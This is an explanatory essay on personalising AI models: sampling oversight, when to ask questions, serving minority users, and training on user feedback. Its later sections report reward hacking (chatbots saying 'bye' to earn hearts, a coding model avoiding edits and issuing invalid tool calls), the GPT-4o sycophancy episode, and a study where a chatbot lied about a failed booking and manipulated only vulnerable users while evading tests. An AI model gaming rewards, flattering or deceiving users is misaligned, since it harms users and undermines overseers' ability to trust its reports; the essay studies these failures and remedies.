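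Random selection also makes the checks representative. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano points out that a system can fail because its training cases differ from those it later encounters. If the overseer labels a random sample of live decisions, and the system can't predict which ones, it can't detect any difference between the checked decisions and the rest. A system that does well on the checked decisions should then do well on the others too. Thumbs-ups aren't guaranteed to be representative, because users choose what to rate.

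Suppose the email assistant makes 10,000 decisions a year and the user reviews a random 100 of them, or about two a week. If she disagrees with four, the assistant's true error rate is probably between 2% and 10%. That estimate is accurate enough to show whether the assistant is as reliable as it predicts. Participants in the Android permission study described earlier were similarly asked about one request a day out of thousands.

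Random checks work much less well when errors are rare and harmful. Suppose one decision in 10,000 would seriously offend an important client. If the user reviews 100 of those decisions at random, there is only a 1% chance that the reviews will include it. On average, the assistant would make about a hundred such mistakes for each one a review caught. At the 0.001% review rate in Christiano's example, it would make about 100,000. The review might also come after the email had gone out, when it could prevent only later mistakes.

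Finding no errors in a review is not very reassuring. If a user reviews 100 decisions and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3%. To be equally confident that it is below one in 10,000, she would have to review about 30,000 decisions without finding an error.

A commenter on Arbital raises a related problem. Suppose a human would make an important remark in about one round of instructions out of a hundred. A system that predicts the most likely response will leave it out every time. Each prediction is reasonable, since it is right 99% of the time, but omitting the remark from all hundred rounds could be catastrophic. The commenter anticipates the reply that a human who had not yet made the remark would be very likely to make it by the hundredth round, so a good predictor would include it then. That works only if the human keeps track of what is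 still unsaid. If each objection depends on the details of a single round, the predictor may never consider one likely.

The assistant can avoid this mistake by weighing each possible response by its probability instead of considering only the most likely one. If there is a 1% chance that the user would object to an email, and sending it against her wishes would do 1,000 units of harm, the expected harm is 10 units. That easily justifies asking her a question that does 0.3 units of harm. Random checks can help show whether the assistant's 1% estimates are right.

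This still fails if the assistant sees almost no chance of a serious objection and such cases are too rare for the checks to find. For actions like deleting files or making large payments, a designer can require the assistant to ask every time, much as Christiano suggested for high stakes. If each question puts a burden of 0.3 units on the user and a mistake would do 10,000 units of harm, the requirement is worthwhile as long as it prevents at least one mistake in about 33,000 questions.

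## Who is badly served when the assistant guesses?

An assistant that asks only when the expected benefit outweighs the burden of asking can do well on average and still fail the same people every time. Suppose nine in ten users of an email assistant like short, direct emails and the rest like long, polite ones. The assistant will write a short, direct email for every new user. Most will be happy with it, and the others will have to fix it or put up with it.

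Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, model this problem mathematically. Each user has a yes-or-no taste on $n$ features of the result, such as whether an email opens with a greeting. Users come from two groups with opposite tastes on every feature, but each person's taste on any one feature flips with probability $p$. The assistant knows the size of the groups and the value of $p$. It can't ask a user which group she belongs to, because the groups may have no obvious names or she may not want to say. It can only ask about $k$ of the features and guess the rest. If $B$ of its guesses are wrong, the user's utility is

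$$U = n - k - B.$$

Asking a question is as bad as guessing wrong, so a question is worthwhile only if its answer also improves the guesses about other features.

Take ten features, two groups of equal size and a probability $p = 0.1$ that a user's taste on any feature departs from her group's. If the assistant asks nothing, half of its guesses are right and the average utility is 5. If it asks one question and assumes that her other tastes match the group her answer points to, each guess has an 82% chance of being right, because both tastes may follow her group (0.9 × 0.9) or both may depart from it (0.1 × 0.1). Nine such guesses give an average utility of 7.38. A second question would lower this to 6.56, because it leaves one fewer guess and doesn't make the others more accurate on average. A matching answer doesn't change the guesses, and a conflicting one makes both groups equally likely.

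If $p$ is 0.4, people resemble their group much less. After one question, each guess is right only 52% of the time and the utility is 4.68, so the assistant should guess without asking. With ten features and equal groups, a question is worth asking only if $p$ is below one third.

Now suppose that 90% of users belong to one group and $p$ is 0.1 again. Guessing the majority's taste on every feature gives an average utility of 8.2, and asking one question lowers it to 7.38. A user who gives the minority's answer is as likely to be a majority user with one odd taste as a minority user, so the assistant has no reason to change its guesses and should not ask. Majority users then get an average of 9 and minority users get 1.

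### How much the worst-off should count

The assistant could serve minority users better, but it would serve everyone else somewhat worse. It could follow each group's tastes on half of the features, or ask everyone two questions and switch to the minority's tastes if both answers match them.

| Strategy | Majority users | Minority users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the majority's tastes | 9.0 | 1.0 | 8.2 |
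| Give each group half of the features | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Ask everyone two questions | 7.1 | 6.0 | 7.0 |

Asking is much better than compromising here, since both groups do better answering two questions than receiving a mixture. A real mixture might be even worse, because a curt email with an elaborate greeting could annoy everyone.

To compare such strategies, Park and colleagues use a measure of welfare with a parameter $\gamma$ for how much inequality matters:

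$$W = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[U^{1-\gamma}\big].$$

When $\gamma$ is 0, this is the average utility. As $\gamma$ grows, low utilities count for more, until only the worst outcomes matter.

With equal groups and $p = 0.1$, the best number of questions first rises as the assistant gives more weight to the worst-off users, then falls back to zero. It falls because, however many questions the assistant asks, there is a tiny chance that all its remaining guesses are wrong, which leaves the user with a utility of 0. An assistant designed only to avoid that outcome should make as many guesses as possible, because ten guesses are less likely to be all wrong than nine. With ten features, a mixed set of guesses is entirely wrong for about 6 users in a million if the assistant asks no questions, and for about 12 in a million if it asks one. Few designers would give up useful questions to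 avoid something so rare, so the rise seems more relevant to real assistants than the fall.

Park and colleagues also tried the idea on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as liked and the other eight as not liked. The simulated assistant asked about some kinds and guessed the most likely answer for the rest, and each question lowered utility by 0.3. Asking four questions gave the highest average utility. The best number of questions rose to nine when $\gamma$ was 5, and to all ten when $\gamma$ was 10.

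The last result doesn't show that asking about everything is the fairest choice. Everyone in the data likes exactly two of the ten kinds, so an assistant that asked nothing and guessed "not liked" for all ten would be wrong exactly twice for each person. By the researchers' formula, everyone would then get 8, compared with 7 when the assistant asks all ten questions. The experiment does show that, under one way of guessing, concern for the worst-off can change the best number of questions.

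The model makes other assumptions that real assistants can't rely on. It assumes that designers know how many groups there are and how closely people resemble their group, but designers rarely do. It also treats every answer as true and every question as equally burdensome for everyone.

### One answer for everybody

Silent guessing also makes the results uniform. In the example with a 90% majority, every user gets the same email, although only 35% of majority users share all ten of the majority's tastes. A model that asks questions can vary its output, but only as much as users' answers differ.

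Chatbots already give rather uniform answers. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) showed 15,000 people in five countries everyday requests and asked them to choose among responses that expressed different values. For someone struggling with a loss, for instance, one response might offer religious comfort and another secular advice. People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers also gave the requests to 21 language models. Nearly all the models' English responses leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and they matched only 41% of people's preferences. The main analysis left out cases where people chose a language model's default response, so the real mismatch may be smaller.

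Uniform answers also make unusual preferences harder to learn, because people can't react to options they never see. When Zhang and colleagues drew four responses from a model in the usual way, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Asking the model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. This adds little work when the company is collecting training data, but in everyday use somebody has to read the extra drafts.

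### How well language models predict unusual people

Users whose preferences go against a stereotype most need a language model to use the evidence in their conversations, but OpenAI's models did worst for these users in a test by Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2025). *PersonaMem-v2* used simulated users who revealed their preferences indirectly, for example in an email they wanted the chatbot to improve. The models identified 48.9% of preferences that fitted a stereotype of the user, 41.6% of neutral ones and 33.0% of those that went against the stereotype. Random guessing scores 25% on the multiple-choice version of the test. Newer models may do better overall.

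Models trained to predict individual users' choices have the same weakness. *PAFO* (Zhao, Ni et al., 2026) compared several on datasets in which some preferences were much rarer than others. One model correctly predicted 89% of majority users' choices between two responses, but only 34% of minority users' choices. A coin toss would get 50%, so the model was often predicting the majority's preference for people who held the opposite one. A better method scored 89% for majority users and 70% for minority users.

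PAFO reduces this gap by training a separate model for each group, then a single model to reproduce all their judgements. On the same dataset, it scored 91% for majority users and 75% for minority users. Helping the minority therefore doesn't have to hurt the majority. However, training requires knowing which group each user belongs to, and some of the users were simulated.

Demographic information can raise average accuracy while making individuals look more typical than they are. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models could predict 1,000 people's answers to questions about values. When GPT-5.1 received details such as age, education and occupation, the correlation between its predictions and people's answers rose from 0.58 to 0.61. But for 80.8% of people, its predictions were closer to the typical answers of their demographic group than their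 own answers were. If the predictions were replaced with the answers of another person from the same group, the figure would be about 50%.

This doesn't prove that the model reasoned badly, because the typical answer for someone's group may be the best available guess when the model knows only her age and job. The harm comes when an assistant treats this guess as knowledge about her. When GPT-5.1 received a simulated conversation with the person instead of her details, the figure fell to 32.4%, but the correlation also fell, to between 0.54 and 0.57.

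More information about a person improves predictions less than one might hope. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a language model people's answers to more than 500 questions and asked it to predict how they would respond in 19 new studies. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random answers score 0.629, the model scored 0.748 with the full answers and 0.746 with only 14 demographic facts. The full answers helped it predict how people differed from one another, but the correlation was only 0.20. Predictions were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

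A model can also be accurate on average but make large errors for people at one extreme. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had older models fill in a personality questionnaire for 125 people after reading their Facebook posts. GPT-4's average error for openness to experience was 0.5 points on a five-point scale, but it ranged from about 0.2 for the most open quarter of people to about 1.1 for the least open quarter. Most people in the sample scored high on openness, so a model that assumed everyone was open would look fairly accurate.

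### New, quiet, shared and tired users

People with ordinary tastes can also be badly served if the assistant knows too little about them. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) gave 12 models three facts about each of 150 invented users, then asked for things like a birthday present or a description of the user's home. Between 35% and 49% of what the models wrote about a user was not supported by the three facts. Some tasks almost required invention, but the rate was still 27% for the most concrete tasks. In a small pilot with two invented users, most models kept adding guesses to their notes, and several almost never removed any. A wrong guess on the first day could therefore affect responses for months.

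A few well-chosen comparisons can give a new user a better start. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), Peng, Bigham and Wu asked 20 people to judge the same 600 pairs of app screens. On average, two people agreed on only 62% of the pairs, where chance would give 50%. The researchers' system asks a newcomer to make eight comparisons, which takes two or three minutes, and then models her taste as a blend of the earlier users' tastes rather than assigning her to one group. She might share one person's liking for dark screens and another's for simple layouts. Twelve new users preferred the system's choices over screens based on their own written preferences. The method still can't help someone whose taste none of the 20 earlier users shared.

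People who rarely give feedback can use a service for years and still be as hard to predict as new users. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) found that 60% of people on a video service reported as unwanted at most one in every thousand videos they saw. The service has to guess their dislikes from the complaints of others, whose tastes may differ.

On a shared account, the assistant may mistake two people for one. If one partner always shortens drafts and the other always lengthens them, the record looks like one person with changeable tastes. Medium-length drafts would suit neither partner, and further questions about length would get conflicting answers. Asking who is writing would be more useful. Direct evidence on shared accounts is scarce, but Jiang and colleagues tested a related skill. Their simulated users sometimes passed on messages from other people, and the models had to avoid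 treating the other person's preferences as the user's. The models succeeded only 17.5% of the time.

Answering questions is a serious burden for some people, such as the participants with paralysis whose comparison task researchers stopped after half an hour. In the example with a 90% majority, asking two questions raises a minority user's utility from 1 to 6. If each question lowers her utility by 4 instead of 1, she ends up with about 0 after two questions, so she does badly whether the assistant asks or guesses. She would benefit most from stating her preferences once and having the assistant apply them for a long time.

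### Asking the people who don't seem to fit

In the same example, the assistant could instead ask each user one question, and ask a second only if the first answer is unusual for the majority. Minority users would still average 6.0, while majority users would average 7.9 instead of the 7.1 they get when everyone answers two questions. The overall average would be 7.8, still below the 8.2 from silent guessing. But if each question subtracted 0.5 instead of 1, this strategy would average 8.3, so even a designer who didn't care about inequality would prefer it to silent guessing.

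An assistant with some history could skip the first question and look for reactions that don't fit the majority. One minority user in ten would go unnoticed because they would give a typical first answer, and half of the people who got the second question would be majority users with one unusual taste. Minority users would also have to answer more questions, 1.9 on average compared with 1.1 for majority users.

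### Letting people see and correct their profiles

An assistant can instead show users what it has inferred and let them correct it. Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, describe how Meta does this on Instagram and Facebook. A language model turns a person's recent activity into a list of interests, and the system checks each one against what the person did. The user can remove "Reality TV" or add "Painting", and later inferences can't undo these changes.

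The 393 people who reviewed their lists rated about 88.5% of the interests as accurate. But an accurate list can still leave out what makes someone unusual. In a separate test, about 81% of the first ten interests the model produced matched lists that users had checked and completed, but those ten probably covered only about a quarter of the interests on the lists. Adding a missing interest is harder than striking out a wrong one, because the user has to think of the missing one herself.

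A correction also has to change what the system does. If someone adds "Painting" without ever having looked at a painting video, her viewing history gives an ordinary recommender no basis for showing her one. Meta's system therefore searches for matching videos, raises them in the ranking and reserves some of the top places for them. When Guo and colleagues removed these steps one after another in an experiment with users, each removal cut the share of new interests that led to a matching video the same day by 9 to 14 percentage points. This is easier for a writing assistant, which can put the corrected description directly in its instructions for the next draft.

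Most people don't seem to manage their profiles actively. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 entries that ChatGPT had saved about its users. Only 4% followed a request to remember or forget something, and 25 of the 80 participants had ever made one. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), 4.64% of 7,051 entries came from direct commands. These figures don't show how many people deleted entries on the settings page. They also don't show that people were unhappy, since Dash and colleagues found that 84% of the entries reflected what the user had said.

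Recommender systems show a similar pattern. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) cites earlier research that people rarely use buttons such as "See less often", and that the buttons often have little effect. In interviews for *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (2025), few people had explored the settings. Some expected no help from them, and others couldn't find them or didn't know they existed. Nine people instead tried to train the system by deliberately choosing what to click on, and four tried to leave no trace by not reacting to things. These tactics take effort and make people's clicks a worse guide to what they like.

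People use controls that are easy to see. Participants in *Beyond Centralization* (2026), a trial of a recommender built around user control, made 248 changes to their settings. But they had joined a study of such a system, so they were probably more interested in its settings than most people. An assistant could reach more users by showing one inference when it matters, such as "I kept this short because you usually shorten my drafts", with a button to change it. This would add a small burden to each draft.

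Visible profiles are meant to give users more control, but on a shared account they can expose private information to anyone else who uses it. Dash and colleagues found health information in the saved entries of 35% of participants.

Letting people correct a system's guesses about them can also have effects its designer didn't expect. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, gave half of 102 Americans a news recommender that displayed their inferred political leanings and interests, with sliders to adjust them. The other half could only vote articles up or down. The sliders made people more aware of how one-sided their news was. Compared with people who could only vote, those with sliders were more likely to move towards moderate articles if they began with extreme ones, and somewhat more likely to move towards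 extreme articles if they began with moderate ones. The range of political views in the recommendations narrowed in both groups.

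## What happens when an assistant is trained to earn the feedback it predicts?

Developers can use an email assistant's feedback model, which predicts the user's reactions, as the target for training the language model that writes its drafts. The language model writes several drafts of each email, the feedback model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model's weights to make drafts like the high-scoring ones more likely. After thousands of rounds, nearly everything the language model writes scores well.

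A feedback model learns what tends to accompany good reactions, which may not be what causes them. Suppose the assistant has mostly used "Thanks so much!" to end easy replies about scheduling, and the user sent 90% of those replies unchanged. The feedback model will give the phrase a high score. This does little harm until training makes the assistant use the phrase so often that it appears even in condolence letters. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, or raising the measured score in ways that don't serve its purpose.

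The user will delete that phrase, and the feedback model can learn from the deletion. But new reactions won't correct the model if she likes something that is bad for her, such as an assistant that praises every idea she has. Telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests is called *sycophancy*.

### Meta's love reactions

People who use Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can give a response a heart, which the company calls a love reaction. Only about 0.1% of responses get one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a feedback model to predict these hearts from a million responses, after raising the share with hearts to 10%. The model scored a response with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time.

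The model was much better at comparing whole versions of the chatbot than at scoring single responses, because its errors mostly cancel out when averaged over thousands of responses. Han and colleagues took ten versions, none trained directly to earn love reactions, and averaged the model's scores for each version's responses to the same 10,000 prompts. These averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in love reactions when real people used each version.

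The researchers then used the feedback model as a reward to train three chatbots, which differed only in how much weight the training gave to predicted hearts. All three were also rewarded for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), as scored by models trained on expert annotations. Each chatbot then answered about a million prompts from real users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
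|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million responses | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe responses in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users did give more hearts, although the true increase for the smaller weight could be anywhere from about 1% to 19%. Han and colleagues estimated that helpfulness fell by 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger one. This result is less direct than the rise in hearts because another model, not users, scored helpfulness.

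The trained chatbots were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual company. The feedback model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so the extra hearts are evidence that people liked the chatbots' tone but little evidence about their accuracy.

The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average response to receive one. Training on this association taught the chatbot to end conversations. In one high-scoring response, the chatbot answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing them a wonderful day. The chatbot with the larger weight sometimes responded to gibberish by repeatedly saying goodbye.

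### Rewards that change how often an assistant asks

Both of Meta's trained chatbots also ended responses with follow-up questions, such as "How can I help you further?", about half as often. Many of these questions are filler, but the training could discourage useful ones too. When a user said their day was going badly, the ordinary response ended by asking what was on their mind, while the higher-scoring response ended by offering a list of resources.

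One likely reason is that the feedback model scores each response separately, while the benefit of a question comes in the next response. Suppose users give hearts to 1 in 1,000 direct answers, 2 in 1,000 answers that follow a clarifying question, and none of the questions. Asking first would double the share of answers that get hearts. But training that scores one response at a time would teach the chatbot to answer immediately, because questions get no hearts.

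A different reward can make an assistant ask too much. Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, trains its model Composer on users' reactions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle in which Cursor collects reactions to the current model, updates it, checks it on standard tests and releases the new version. The cycle can take as little as five hours. In live tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

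Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. At one point, it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward kept favoring questions no matter how many Composer asked. If this had continued, Composer would have made far fewer edits. Jackson and colleagues noticed the trend while monitoring the model and changed the reward.

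They don't give the formula, but a simple one can produce the same behaviour. Suppose an edit earns 1 point if the user keeps it and loses 1 point if she undoes it, while a question earns 0. If $p$ is the chance that she keeps the edit, editing has an expected reward of $2p - 1$. The model therefore gets a higher expected reward by asking whenever $p$ is below 50%, even if the user has no more information about the bug than the model has. When $p$ is 60%, it will edit without asking, even if a five-second question would raise $p$ to 95%.

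Subtracting 0.2 points for each question would lower the threshold from 50% to 40%, but it would penalize useful questions as much as useless ones. Training would reward useful questions only if it applied the value-of-information calculation and gave each question credit for the edit that follows it.

Composer also exploited a gap in the data. When it needs to read a file or run a program, it issues a command called a tool call. Cursor originally left out examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid negative scores by issuing invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor now counts invalid calls as failures.

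Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when real people are trying to get work done, because they object to it. That is plausible for broken commands and needless questions, but much less so for flattery, because the users who would have to object enjoy it.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, which hundreds of millions of people used through ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a user who told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

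OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several rewards at once. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

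A weighted sum shows how this can happen. Let $R_{\text{main}}$ be the main reward for response $y$, $\hat{p}$ the predicted chance of a thumbs-up, and $w$ the weight on thumbs:

$$R(y) = (1-w)\,R_{\text{main}}(y) + w\,\hat{p}(y).$$

Suppose an honest response has a main reward of 0.8 and a 40% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering one has a main reward of 0.6 and a 70% chance. The honest response scores higher as long as the weight $w$ is below 0.4. At 0.3, it scores 0.68 and the flattering one scores 0.63. If another change to the training adds 0.1 to the flattering response's score, the flattering response wins, although neither that change nor the thumbs-up reward would have been enough alone. OpenAI's posts don't give its real weights.

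The model's results on OpenAI's usual tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in a live trial seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because users had reacted well, and later said this decision was wrong.

The live trial could not easily have revealed the problem, because it relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If people like flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will do well on all of these measures, no matter how many people take part.

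By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed ChatGPT's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about a day. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In August 2025, it said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it had changed how it used feedback, was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, and also looks at whether people return each day, week or month.

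OpenAI did not give up on user feedback. In December 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported on a memo from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Mint also ran the story, as *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). The fuller text, *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), quotes Altman's request to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals".

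According to people who worked on GPT-4o, OpenAI had trained it heavily on users' choices between two responses, which ChatGPT asked for millions of times a day. This hardly improved the model's results on science or reasoning. But the model did far better than expected on LM Arena, a site where visitors vote between chatbots' responses, and the number of daily ChatGPT users rose sharply. Some employees had warned that relying too much on these choices could make the model unsafe.

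OpenAI told the newspaper that it had since limited the influence of user feedback and that it balances feedback against expert review and safety testing. Outsiders can't tell how large the change was without the weights or the results of those tests.

### Learning which users to manipulate

Researchers had seen more extreme versions of this problem in simulation before the GPT-4o update. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B, on thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs from users simulated by language models. The chatbot had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in most of their scenarios.

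In one scenario, a user asks the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails. The user can't see the failure and tends to react badly when told about it. After training, the chatbot claimed the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip. In another scenario, users talk about a temptation, such as drug use, and reward the chatbot for encouraging them, which it learned to do.

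Not everyone would reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of users who did to 2%. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Treating the two groups differently earns the highest average reward across all users, so training a chatbot to win each user's approval can produce this behaviour without anyone intending it.

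Such behaviour is easy to miss in testing. If a chatbot harms 2% of users, a random sample of 1,000 conversations will contain about 20 harmful ones, and a standard set of test questions may contain none of the cues that trigger the behaviour. Williams and colleagues ran public tests for sycophancy and toxicity on their chatbots and often found no clear change from before training, and no difference when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

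Adding ordinary safety examples did little to prevent the behaviour, even at up to 75% of the training data, though it did improve the chatbot's scores on safety tests. The researchers also used another language model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking scenario the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and instead steered people away from making one, which was harder for the filter to detect.

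Language models simulated all of these users, and the researchers designed the scenarios so that harmful responses would earn approval. The experiments therefore show that an assistant can learn in training to find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how many real people react this way.

Ratings from real users give some idea of what such training might reward. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify more than 500,000 user-rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude by their potential to leave users with false beliefs, replace their own value judgments or lead them to act against their values. For each kind of harm, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

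The ratings differed when there were signs that harm had happened. Conversations in which people had apparently adopted false beliefs still had more thumbs-ups than average. People who had acted against their values, for example by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it, gave far fewer thumbs-ups. Unlike someone who regrets a message, someone who has accepted a false belief usually doesn't know that something went wrong.

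This does not prove that people prefer harmful responses, because nobody rated a safer response to the same message. Such conversations may also attract people who rate everything generously. In a separate sample of ordinary conversations, fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort someone's beliefs.

Sharma and colleagues then tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They had Claude write 32 responses to each of 360 prompts designed to invite harmful ones, and used the reward model to choose among them. This did not change the rate of harmful responses much in either direction, so the reward model lacked the apparent bias in users' thumbs-ups but did little to prevent harmful responses.

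When people compare two responses directly, their preference for agreement seems fairly weak. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human choices. In one, paid workers preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points for votes on Chatbot Arena (later LM Arena) and 1.5 points in a collection designed to capture diverse values across five countries. Many of the choices in favor of the more agreeable response were reasonable, because the user was right.

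The differences were larger when a user had made a mistaken claim about morality or other people. Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while people in the five-country collection slightly favoured the less agreeable one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that the collections used different participants, examples and kinds of judgment. Voters may choose the response they enjoy, while participants in a study of values may think harder about which response is better.

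A weak preference in the data can have a strong effect after training. Suppose people choose the more agreeable of two otherwise equal responses 54% of the time. A reward model that learns this will score the agreeable response slightly higher, and an assistant that always picks the higher-scoring response will pick the agreeable one every time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies this kind of amplification mathematically and traces it to people's preferences, so a more accurate reward model would not remove it.

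### Remedies and their limits

A small weight on feedback prevents the most obvious failures. At a weight of 0.1, Han and colleagues saw none of the repeated goodbyes that appeared at 0.3. But the chatbot with the smaller weight still said "bye" almost three times as often as the one with no weight on hearts, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. It also gained only about a third as many extra hearts as the chatbot with the larger weight. Developers can only tune a weight against side effects they measure, as Meta did by counting goodbyes. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy.

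Adding rewards for helpfulness and safety also limits the damage, but in a weighted sum a high enough approval score can make up for a poor score on anything else. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a response is already helpful enough. In the earlier example, a minimum main reward of 0.7 would rule out the flattering response however many thumbs-ups it earned. Google's recommender had a similar cut-off for predicted satisfaction. But a minimum works only if the problem lowers the main reward, and a correct but flattering answer might pass easily.

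Longer-term signals avoid some mistakes that immediate reactions encourage. A user who is falsely told that a flight is booked may give a thumbs-up, then complain after discovering the error at the airport. Cursor expects feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result. Longer-term signals are also harder to learn from, because someone who returns to a chatbot next week may be reacting to any of fifty responses, or to none. Han and colleagues found that hearts and thumbs-ups were associated with a somewhat higher chance that new users would still be active in their second week, but warned that it is much harder to predict from responses whether users will return than whether they will give a heart.

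Rewarding an assistant for return visits might also encourage sycophancy, since the GPT-4o training that made ChatGPT more sycophantic also increased its daily users. Williams and colleagues expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over long conversations improve, although their own attempts at such training, with up to ten steps, were too unstable to show this.

Another approach is to ask people for their judgment only after they know how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping chatbot. For example, a customer who needs an 8K television can't see which models have that resolution and has to ask. If the chatbot falsely says that one does, the customer leaves happy and later finds out that it doesn't.

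An immediate rating depends on what the customer believes after the conversation. If $b_y$ stands for those beliefs after response $y$, and $U(s)$ is the value to the customer of the true situation $s$, the rating reflects

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim b_y}[U(s)].$$

The chatbot can raise this number by finding a better television or by making the customer believe a bad one is good. Liang and colleagues' method removes the second option. A language model simulates what the customer buys and whether the purchase meets the requirement, and the evaluator sees this outcome before rating the conversation. The chatbot's claims can still affect what the customer buys, but they can't change whether the television has 8K resolution.

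Researchers trained one chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings given in hindsight. A language model gave both sets of ratings. 200 people then each tried one of the two chatbots. A person's utility was −1 if they bought a product that didn't meet their requirement, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1 if they bought a suitable product, with the cheapest one scoring 1.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
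|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The ratings people gave before learning the outcome barely indicated which chatbot had served them better. This is good evidence that hindsight can correct misleading feedback. It also supports Paul Christiano's proposal to predict an overseer's considered judgment instead of an instant reaction.

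Shopping suits the method unusually well because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. It is much harder to simulate what will happen if someone leaves a partner or changes careers, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of events will need more elaborate simulations. Some people also never discover that they were misled. Most of the Claude users who had acted on false beliefs still held them, so they would probably give another thumbs-up if asked again later.

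Developers can also penalise agreement directly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* describes this as fairly simple if they can reliably detect agreement, but leaves open whether it would sacrifice other benefits of training on people's preferences. An assistant should still agree when the user is right, such as when she says she wants shorter emails. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that reducing a user's influence on a model can also make it less likely to change its answers for good reasons, which would be a serious fault in an assistant meant to learn from corrections.

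*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes labelling the evaluator instead. During training, each prompt includes a label showing how readily the evaluator rewards agreement. When people use the model, the label describes an evaluator that doesn't reward agreement at all. This is meant to make the model apply that stricter standard, even though the standard never appeared in training. The experiment on sycophancy uses one-digit addition, where the right answer is never in doubt, so even a clear success would be weak evidence that the method works for questions without a clear answer, such as advice on someone's marriage.

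Replacing users with automated judges doesn't remove the pressure to agree, because even well-meant instructions to a judge can reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model turn values such as empathy and supportiveness into grading rules, then trained a small model on them. Training with rules that emphasised these values produced inappropriate agreement 2.95 percentage points more often than training with rules that played them down. The effect was modest, and the researchers had deliberately picked values likely to cause it.

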